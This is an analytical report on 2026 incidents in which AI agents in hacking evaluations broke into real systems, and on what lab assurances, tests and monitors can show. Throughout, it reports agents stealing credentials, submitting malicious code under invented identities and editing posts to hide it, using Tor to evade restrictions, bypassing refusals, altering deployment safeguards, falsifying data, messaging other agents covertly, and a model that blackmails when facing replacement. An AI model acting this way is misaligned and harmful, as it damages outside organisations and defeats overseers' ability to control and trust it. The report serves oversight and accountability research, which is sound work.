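METR saw a possible source of such shared errors when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, which METR had review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. A monitor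 with a narrower question might do better than an analyst summarizing a long transcript. But adding another model with the same weakness would help less than adding a network barrier, which doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

In its account of preparing Astra for release, OpenAI also describes detection and containment as a second layer of defense behind the model's own alignment, in both its research and its products. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

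OpenAI could test the safeguards claim more directly. It now runs ExploitGym in hardened environments with strict monitoring. There, it could give agents the production safeguards from the start, along with a message board that already contains other agents' discoveries. It could then remove one safeguard at a time, and repeat the test with a developer's own harness and with Daybreak's settings. If it published the number of separate groups and the number of bad runs in each, outsiders could work out how much protection each kind of customer has.

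## Do models behave in tests as they do in use?

Production safeguards matter less if the model behind them has no tendency to attack systems outside its task. OpenAI also offers customers reassurance about the model itself, saying they do not use the one that did most of the damage in July. How reassuring that is depends on whether released models share the tendency and whether tests can reveal it.

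### What GPT-5.6 Sol did

METR estimates that about 95 percent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on the internal-only research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. There were roughly 700 attackers, so about 35 ran on a model that customers use.

The research model's agents led the attack, and Sol's agents mostly used what others had found. One Sol agent repeated an exploit, and another copied private rows into a public dataset. According to OpenAI, a third took a credential from the message board and read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models. Another checked that a user's leaked Hugging Face credentials worked and created a repository. At Organization 1, an agent running on Sol used leaked credentials to add a tag to a software image.

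OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched on each model, so the 95-to-5 split doesn't show how inclined each model was to attack. If 5 percent of all the agents ran on Sol, the two models joined at the same rate. METR's transcripts allow a rough comparison among agents that had already found the message board. Of 1,196 such transcripts, 122 came from Sol and 1,074 from the research model. The split implies about 35 attackers on Sol and 665 on the research model, which would be 29 percent and 62 percent of those agents. Sol agents that found the board therefore seem to have joined the attack less readily, though a good number still did.

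The research model was also not very unusual. It was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR understood that it had not been trained to comply with every request or built to demonstrate dangerous behavior, though OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained and used the model.

After the incident, OpenAI tested whether Sol would attack off-limits systems without the research model's agents leading it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes unusually hard ExploitGym tasks with a honeypot, a decoy that an agent has no permission to attack. OpenAI hid a second copy of the flag in an internal package registry, which had a token-renewal flaw much like the one agents had exploited in Artifactory. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4 percent of runs at maximum reasoning effort and without production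 safeguards. In a sample of its runs, Sol speculated about finding and contacting other agents 43 percent of the time.

The tendency behind the July attack is therefore not limited to an unreleased prototype. OpenAI's own evidence shows that the model claim does not hold for Sol, so customers have to rely on the safeguards.

### What a shared family implies about Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, is a harder case because one of the models that gained administrator access inside OpenAI on July 19 came from the same family, though it had different post-training. OpenAI has not said whether the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face also belongs to that family.

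Models in one family usually start from the same pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, so they probably have similar abilities. If the July 19 model could forge an administrator credential from leftover keys, Astra probably could too. Whether Astra would do it is much less certain, because post-training can teach one model to avoid what another in its family does. But different post-training only suggests that Astra might behave differently, and someone has to test Astra to find out whether it does.

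OpenAI did, and so did Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The system card reports these rates of misconduct:

| Test | Counted as misconduct | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot in hard hacking tasks | Substantial attack on the decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| Auto-review has just refused an action | Retrying it or getting around the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Work task blocked by a warning or access error | Looking for a way around the block | 64% | 19% |
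| Message board with improper instructions | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Apollo's simulated research on model welfare | Falsifying data labels | 36% | 0.17% |

Astra did much better in every test. OpenAI built the auto-review and warning tests after it finished training Astra, so Astra cannot have learned the answers during training. OpenAI also says it did not create training tasks to target the honeypot, although it did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions elsewhere in training. These results are good evidence that Astra's post-training changed its behavior in situations it hadn't trained on.

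In its own test, AISI gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. In some runs it offered malicious code to an open-source project after building trust with useful contributions, and invented identities to deceive the developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took malicious actions in 2 of 500 runs.

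OpenAI's honeypot and AISI's exercises both test whether a model stuck on a hacking task will attack something else. Astra never did so in the honeypot but did in about an eighth of runs in AISI's exercises. The honeypot result therefore shows that Astra leaves that kind of decoy alone, not that it has lost the tendency to attack other targets when stuck.

### Misconduct that training rewarded

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader checks only the result, cheating successfully scores as well as doing the task as intended, so training also makes cheating more likely.

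OpenAI found this pattern when it reviewed the written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the research model. According to OpenAI's companion piece, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, inspected network settings and probed the limits of their tools over the run. Some of these attempts succeeded and earned rewards. Faults in OpenAI's training systems made the problem worse because they left some tasks impossible to solve as intended, so agents could score on those tasks only by going around the restrictions.

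Unauthorized messaging developed differently. OpenAI teaches its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes this training led agents without the tool to share work in other ways. The exchanges often began with a note an agent had left itself as a memory aid. The overall rate of unauthorized messages stayed about level during the run, but the rate of more serious ones, such as those passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI says training reinforced this behavior too, and that it occurred in rare cases in "some OpenAI models", not only the research model.

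An experiment at Anthropic suggests that models can carry such lessons over to other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew a model could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to programming scores. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of runs.

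Anthropic tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training that used chat-like questions. The model then behaved well on such questions but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so a lab that had tested only conversations would have thought the repair had worked. The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere.

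The researchers had deliberately taught their model how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show that OpenAI's training had the same effect. But given the result, OpenAI can't assume that a habit of probing package servers will stay confined to them.

### How a habit can reach a later model

A lab can pass on what a model learned to later models even if it never releases that model. The most direct way is to continue training from the same weights, which gives the new model the old one's habits unless later training removes them. A new model trained on an older model's answers, a method called distillation, may copy the older model's shortcuts along with its skills. A lab may also pretrain a new model on text written by an older one.

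A habit can recur even when the models are not linked. If a lab reuses a flawed task and a grader that rewards the cheat, each new model has the same chance to learn it. The lab could prevent this by repairing the task, but not by deleting the research model.

OpenAI's plans address each of these routes to some extent. The company intends to test the alignment of models throughout development, including those used only as teachers for distillation, and to filter model-written training data more strictly. It is also expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognizing a broken task and stopping. These measures are sensible, and Astra's results suggest that some may already be working.

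Outsiders can't tell how much any of these routes mattered in July. METR's agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether the research model would have fed into products, for example by generating training data. OpenAI said it never intended to release the model, but that doesn't resolve either question.

### When a model recognizes a test

Test results are harder to apply to a product if the model can tell it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness* and usually measure it by looking for remarks about tests in the model's written reasoning.

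*Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, compared runs in which Claude Opus 4 concluded that its situation was real with runs in which it concluded that it was being tested. The model managed email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs it concluded were real and 6.5 percent of those it concluded were tests.

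The model sorted these runs itself, so the comparison can't prove that the belief caused the behavior. Details of a run might have made both the scenario more convincing and blackmail more likely. But if the belief explains much of the gap, a test that the model recognizes as a test will make it look far safer than it is.

Apollo found remarks showing evaluation awareness in 50.6 percent of Astra's runs at maximum reasoning effort. At the next level down, the rate was 41.1 percent, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. Given this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Transformer likewise notes that it is hard to know whether Astra is safe or just knew it was being graded.

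The true rate of awareness may be higher, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. OpenAI's system card says Astra is less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and can do more without written reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra that a monitor read its reasoning made it write disproportionately less.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's alignment researchers use the broader term *metagaming* for reasoning about graders, rewards or oversight outside the task. The July agents metagamed a great deal, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to satisfy the scorer. An agent fixing a customer's website would not have this reason to attack, because there would be no ExploitGym scorer to fool.

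A model may also do something harmful because it believes its surroundings are simulated. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its exercises were simulations, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in them. If Astra attacked outside targets only when it had correctly recognized a simulation, the 12 percent rate would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. But a model can be wrong about this, and AISI cites earlier security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their task.

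The July attack doesn't fit this explanation well. METR found that agents often wrote that their conduct was unintended, and it found none that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote that the user had authorized only the target server. Another described Hugging Face as an unrelated outside service and its own actions as arguably unauthorized. These agents knew that they were in a test and that Hugging Face was outside it.

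### Testing models on real work

A lab can make a test harder to recognize by building it from tasks that people have given to a model. OpenAI did this with 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex. For each task, OpenAI kept the conversation up to the last step and had Sol and Astra each write a new final turn, using Codex's production harness and system prompt. Another model simulated the tools' responses so that Sol and Astra couldn't damage anything. A monitor then rated the misconduct in each new turn from 0 to 4.

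The system card gives the counts behind the claim in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra received about half as many serious flags:

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks with a flag at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Runs showing evaluation awareness | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Level 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra altered a safeguard that allowed production deployments only from the main branch of the code, then tried to deploy from an unreviewed branch. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which is for misconduct that is part of a broader plan.

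This is much closer to ordinary use than a hacking test, and the rates of serious misconduct are correspondingly low. Still, at Astra's rate of 0.063 percent, a company that gave it 100,000 similar tasks could expect about 63 serious flags. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, the behavior most relevant to whether an agent could cross from a test into production.

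The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI showed a judge a real run beside Astra's simulated one, the judge picked the simulated one as real 42.6 percent of the time. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would have done so 50 percent of the time. Astra still showed signs of knowing it was being tested more than three times as often as Sol. OpenAI therefore also compared only the tasks where neither model had mentioned a test, and found that Astra had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol.

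That check covers awareness that a model writes down, but not awareness it leaves unwritten. The monitor has a similar weakness, because OpenAI judged misconduct from the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reveals less. Some of the improvement could therefore be due to misconduct that the monitor missed. OpenAI treats the simulation mainly as evidence about risk from its internal use of Astra, since customers set different tasks.

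### If good results count, bad ones do too

When OpenAI launched Astra, it called the model its most aligned and cited a test based on the Hugging Face incident as evidence. OpenAI wrote that Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, while Astra never did. This is probably the honeypot test. The figure for Sol is lower here, perhaps because it covers other levels of reasoning effort.

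OpenAI thus used a test without production safeguards as evidence about a product's character, so it can't dismiss a bad result merely because the test lacked those safeguards. If testing without them makes results irrelevant to customers, Astra's result of zero is irrelevant too.

The point follows from how evidence works. Let H be the hypothesis that a model stays within its limits in use. The probability of H before a test has to equal the average of its probabilities after a pass and after a failure, weighted by how likely each result is:

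P(H) = P(pass) × P(H | pass) + P(fail) × P(H | fail)

If a pass would raise the probability of H, a failure must lower it, because the average of the probabilities after each result, weighted by how likely that result is, has to equal the probability before the test. A lab that would have cited a pass as evidence for H therefore has to count a failure as evidence against it.

The two results need not be equally strong evidence, though. Suppose half of all models are safe, meaning that they stay within their limits in use. The table compares a test that models tend to recognize as a test with one they tend to treat as a game.

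| How awareness affects the test | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Chance that a model is safe after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many unsafe models recognize it and behave well | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Many safe models treat it as a game and misbehave | 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

If models behave better in tests than in use, a pass is weak evidence and a failure is strong evidence; if they behave worse in tests, the reverse is true. A lab may therefore give a bad result less weight than a good one if it can show, with evidence from the runs in question, that its models misbehaved because they thought nothing was real. The evidence in the July transcripts is mostly against that explanation.

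OpenAI's system card applies the same caution to both results. It says that the honeypot test describes behavior under test conditions, not in normal production use, and that Astra's zero result doesn't establish that the model would respect every boundary in the real world. OpenAI expanded its discussion of such limits six days after the launch. The shorter safety overview presents Astra's better alignment without this caution about awareness.

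### Capability tests and typical behavior

OpenAI could reply that the July test and the tests of Astra's alignment measure different things. ExploitGym measures what a model can do. OpenAI needs to know this because its "Critical" threshold for hacking is about ability, such as whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. A lab could say, without contradicting itself, that a capability test is the wrong way to measure typical behavior.

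The reply is right that Sol's score on a hacking exercise it was told to solve doesn't show whether it would hack anyone while fixing a customer's spreadsheet. It also gives a good reason not to treat July's numbers as rates for customers. OpenAI had chosen very hard tasks, some of them impossible, and let agents work on them for far longer than its products allow.

Agents in the ExploitGym test attacked Hugging Face, although their instructions were to use only the intended flaw and no tester asked them to break into another company. An agent that does something its instructions forbid reveals a tendency as well as an ability, whatever the test was supposed to measure. OpenAI accepted this when it described the agents' conduct as misaligned and used the same benchmark to build an alignment test.

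The reply therefore limits what we can infer from July about how often a product would misbehave, but what happened is still evidence that Sol has the tendency. The extent to which a product's settings restrain that tendency has to be measured for each kind of work. In OpenAI's simulated office tasks, which it designed to invite mistakes, Sol caused harmful outcomes such as unauthorized purchases or leaked data in 18.8 percent of runs. Adding the confirmation policy that users get by default cut this to 8.0 percent, a much smaller reduction than the hundredfold drop OpenAI reported for attacks on infrastructure.

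## What do incidents at other developers show?

Between late July and mid-September 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google and AISI all reported or confirmed that models had attacked real systems during tests that year, as OpenAI's had. OpenAI also added more cases of its own. AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. The other cases happened in tests run by Irregular, a company that measures models' hacking abilities for the labs.

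### One misconfiguration at four labs

Irregular's tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a secret string. The models were supposed to work offline, but Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that some had internet access by mistake.

Anthropic discovered this after OpenAI announced its own breach on July 21. It searched 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude might have got online, and on July 30 it published Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth incident, among transcripts that the first search had missed. The four incidents were:

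- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company whose website had the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Within about an hour, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
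- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that it tried eight times to leave the exercise, failed, and then took administrator control of an outsider's machine.

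Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had broken into another company. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes Meta's explanation that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model access to the internet. The News, citing The Information, reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the victim's internal systems. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026), a report on American public radio, called Meta's statement "very brief and vague".

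OpenAI learned from Irregular on July 29 that its models had been involved too. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of one test, in which a model attacked a real website because the site's domain matched the fictional target's name. Google's case became public last. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini broke into three companies in May, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository.

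The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the accounts of all four labs' cases, including Meta's, involve a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. Models from several labs may therefore have attacked the same company.

Irregular presents all of these cases as one problem. It told Calcalist that they came from a single scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee gain unauthorized access. But Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The accounts are hard to reconcile unless Irregular counts several variations as one scenario. The Record reports that Irregular gave no total and argued that the cases were "not materially separate incidents", regardless of how many outside organizations they affected.

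Irregular has a point about the cause, because the four labs reported one supplier's mistake rather than four independent failures of containment. But each company that a model broke into still had a breach to deal with. The labs also have few alternatives to Irregular. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) reports that CNBC described it as one of a small number of organizations able to run advanced hacking tests. Irregular was in effect a shared service for the industry, so one mistake there exposed several labs' tests at once. Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

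### The mistake and the models' conduct

Unlike OpenAI's agents in July, the models in Irregular's tests could reach the internet without breaking through a barrier. They did get past the victims' defenses, but mostly with simple methods such as guessing weak passwords and reading exposed credentials.

A mistake like Irregular's is easier to prevent than an attack on an unknown flaw. Someone could have tried to open a public website from the test machine before each run. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

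The mistake is still a reason to doubt isolation claims. Anthropic believed that these tests were offline and told Claude so in its instructions. That was wrong from at least January until July, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed. A company that sincerely says a test can't reach production may be making the same mistake if it knows only how it meant to configure the network.

The open connection explains how the models got online but not why they attacked. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had been told that everything was simulated, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it believed this.

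By September 9, Anthropic had changed its mind about the incidents. It now attributes them partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so as to justify carrying on, and partly to recklessness. When its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized in all four runs that the company was real, but had mostly assumed that it was part of the exercise anyway. Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted misconduct this severe.

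The same experiments cast doubt on Google's reassurance that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it identified its targets as real companies. Anthropic's research model had also stopped, but when the researchers restarted it from earlier points, it kept attacking in most of the new runs, so the original result may have been luck. Google would need to publish similar reruns to show that Gemini stops reliably. Gemini had also already broken in by the time it stopped.

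Newer models seem to do better, but still need containment. In a simulated hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

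### What Anthropic claimed about its own systems

In July, Anthropic made the isolation claim that OpenAI had avoided, writing that the evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure that is "separate from and has no access to" its sensitive internal systems or customer data. Nothing in the four incidents contradicts this claim, and it is plausible because the open connection was in another company's test environment, not in Anthropic's research clusters.

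But the incidents hardly tested the claim, because the models were looking for a fictional company's flag and had no obvious reason to look for it at Anthropic. It is also unclear which internal systems count as "sensitive" in the claim.

A test run at an outside company still has to connect to the lab, because the test environment uses a key to reach the model on the lab's computers through a programming interface (API). Anthropic now recommends that the environment have no other outside connection and that testers keep the keys out of it, so that an agent can't take them. An outsider judging the isolation claim would want to know what an agent could have accessed with the keys used in the earlier tests.

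Anthropic has better evidence about the sandboxes it runs itself. It searched recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This supports the claim for the evaluations it searched, but for its workloads in general, Anthropic says only that training and evaluation have "typically" run in sandboxes isolated from production.

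Anthropic also made the safeguards claim, and was more specific than OpenAI about the evidence. In July it wrote that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the conduct. In September, Anthropic reported separate results for its first three incidents:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers used with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto-mode classifiers, which block dangerous actions in products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
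| New monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event | Would have caught two but missed Mythos 5 |

The last monitor failed because it relied on Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The classifiers did better, so for these incidents the claim holds in a product that uses classifiers, but it doesn't hold for every user of Mythos 5. In August, Anthropic wrote that it was preparing safety practices for partners with access to that model, which "likewise runs without cyber safeguards". For those partners, as for OpenAI's Daybreak customers, the lack of classifiers is not a difference between the test and real use.

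Anthropic could not claim that the models involved were separate from its production models, because Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had both been released. In September, the company wrote that its production models had taken harmful actions against real systems.

### AISI's deliberate internet access

The AISI incident happened between July 25 and 28, before Anthropic had disclosed anything. AISI's agents were attacking simulated networks and had internet access so they could download tools.

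AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 out-of-scope actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol. These actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 percent) and one of the 35 Sol runs (3 percent). The runs were not independent, though. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found its instructions and reused accounts it had left behind.

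In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used several invented identities to pressure the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

AISI discovered the incident on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around network restrictions on GitHub. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had not been monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.

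Part of the cause was again a mistake in the test. Some instructions misled agents into believing that the exercise could not be solved within the rules. But other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. Out-Law also notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

AISI gave nearly the same assurance as OpenAI. It wrote that internet access combined with disabled classifiers was "not reflective" of how the general public gets these models, and that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it had tested. The first statement is right, but the second is less reassuring than it sounds because some approved users could get both models without those classifiers.

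AISI also stressed that no agent had escaped its sandbox. It had isolated the agents from its other systems with virtual machines, and it found that none had tried to break out. This is good evidence that AISI's own systems were not harmed, but weak evidence that the virtual machines would have contained an agent that tried to escape.

The main facts of the five cases are as follows.

| Models under test | What put them online | What they reached | How it came to light | Main reassurance |
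|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's, at Irregular | Misconfiguration | Production systems and user data at outside companies | Anthropic searched old transcripts | Test systems were separate, and product safeguards would have blocked the conduct |
| Meta's, at Irregular | Misconfiguration | Another company's internal systems | Irregular says it told the labs in late July | No model escaped a secure test environment |
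| OpenAI's, at Irregular | Misconfiguration | A real website | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 | The model mistook the site for its target |
| Google's, at Irregular | Misconfiguration | Three companies' systems | Irregular told Google in late July | The model stopped each time |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's, at AISI | AISI allowed it | GitHub and real software developers | AISI's security monitoring | The public gets these models with safeguards |

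None of these cases shows an agent reaching the production systems of the lab that made it. This supports the impact claim but provides little evidence about isolation.

### Agents that work for a lab's own staff

Some agents do a lab's internal work, outside both tests and customer products. For example, an engineer may ask an agent running on an unreleased model to fix a bug in the company's software. The agent may work with the engineer's permissions, and the code it writes may go into production.

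A barrier between testing and production does not contain an agent that the lab has deliberately put in production. A lab could truthfully say that its evaluations can't reach customers' data even while an agent running on the same model edits the program that handles that data.

Anthropic decided in April that it had a problem of this kind. It reports that its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional methods of controlling access and monitoring activity. It reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. It uses sandboxes or classifiers for its most autonomous internal agents, and automatically reviews changes to infrastructure code before they take effect. At the end of August, it was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

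The best outside evidence on internal agents comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the results. When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do.

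METR asked whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

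METR collected incidents involving AI agents from system cards and other public reports, from companies that reported them privately, and from its own tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* reports 44 documented incidents. METR rated each by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it had done to avoid detection. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, mostly to complete the work or appear to have completed it. The companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions, but it varied in quality and could be fooled or disabled.

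METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, so its record contains no clear evidence of lasting hidden goals. In the later incidents, Anthropic likewise found no sign that Claude had pursued any goal beyond its exercises, and AISI concluded that its agents had acted to solve their assigned task.

This is only partly reassuring for production, because an internal agent can do damage there without a hidden goal. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' work, Astra altered a safeguard on production deployments, apparently just to complete its task.

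### Which incidents become public

Nearly every discovery in this series depended on an earlier one. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its transcripts, and Anthropic then told Irregular, which told the other labs. Anthropic found its January incident only because it was assembling transcripts for METR to examine. When Anthropic made its first disclosure, it had reached two of the three organizations involved, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

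The number of incidents a lab reports therefore depends heavily on how hard it has looked. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. After an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) reported no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. A lab that has published neither incidents nor a search may have excellent containment or may not have checked.

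The published numbers also don't give a rate of misconduct. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006 in which Claude could have got online, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of those runs actually had a connection. If only 60 did, the rate among them would be one in ten.

Companies also choose what to announce. TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* reports that Google learned of its incidents in late July. It confirmed them on September 18, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test But Stopped* (2026), Google thought an announcement was unnecessary because its safety checks had worked as intended. That description is generous, since the model entered three real companies during the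 test. Meta's confirmation also came on the day of a press report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI chose not to disclose its agents' takeover of the German-language wiki until Reuters made it public.

According to Out-Law, some commentators suspected the opposite bias and wondered whether the labs were advertising how powerful their models were. That motive could affect the tone of a disclosure, but it doesn't explain why Google and OpenAI kept quiet about incidents until reporters found them.

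A first disclosure can also be incomplete or too favorable to the lab without being dishonest. In six weeks, Anthropic raised its count of incidents from three to four, added that a model had deleted records, and withdrew its view that the failures were mainly operational. It published those corrections itself. Meta's and Google's accounts are much shorter, so they contain far less that outsiders could correct.

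## Who can check a lab's assurance?

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies whose models caused them. To check a company's account, an outsider needs its records, and even with full access can verify little if those records are incomplete. So far, the labs have mostly decided who sees the records and which questions outsiders may answer.

### When finding nothing is good evidence

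A company that finds no sign of an intruder can truthfully say it has no evidence of access, even if it barely looked. It has evidence that there was no access only if its search would probably have found any intruder.

Let *p* be the probability, before anyone searches, that an agent entered production. Let *d* be the probability that the search would detect an entry if one had happened. If the search finds nothing, the probability that an agent entered is

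*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The numerator is the chance that an agent entered and the search missed it, and the denominator is the total chance of finding nothing. For an illustrative starting probability of 20 percent, this gives:

| Chance that the search would detect an entry | Chance that an agent entered, after the search finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.25% |

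For a breach like the one inside OpenAI on July 19, the value of *d* depends mainly on four things. One is whether the logs cover every production system an agent could have entered. Microsoft's logs did not go back far enough to show how its signing key left its systems.

The search also has to cover the whole period of exposure. For the 956 secrets that agents read on July 19, that period began at 14:43 UTC and lasted until OpenAI replaced the last secret that still worked. Stopping the runs did not necessarily end the exposure, because agents tended to leave credentials where others could find them, including on outside services.

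Investigators then need a list of the exposed credentials and what each one gave access to. An agent that logs in with an engineer's password looks much like the engineer, so investigators have to know which logins to check. If none of the credentials worked in production, investigators can skip searching for agents that used them to get in.

Someone also has to show that nobody altered the records. A company can do this by immediately sending a copy of each log entry to a separate system where an intruder can't edit it. OpenAI gave outside investigators a copy of the agents' message board that lacked this protection. It made the copy on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator control of the cluster that ran the board. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board significantly, but could not rule it out.

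Small weaknesses in these four conditions add up. If each independently has a 90 percent chance of being met, and the search fails unless all four are, *d* is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. A clean result would then reduce the 20 percent chance only to about 8 percent.

Even a sincere search can miss something. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because the search left out the relevant transcripts, and the company found the incident only in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also describes the incident.

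Readers can learn from careful wording what kind of evidence a company has. METR limited its statement about its own evaluations to an "initial scan" and to the evidence it "currently" had. OpenAI was similarly careful about other companies, writing that its investigation had not identified evidence of wider harm to Organization 1, where agents had stored stolen credentials.

OpenAI wrote, without qualification, that there was "no impact" on its own customers. This stronger kind of claim needs stronger evidence. OpenAI may well have that evidence, but its technical report does not describe a search of production logs.

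### What the METR and Redwood inquiry covered

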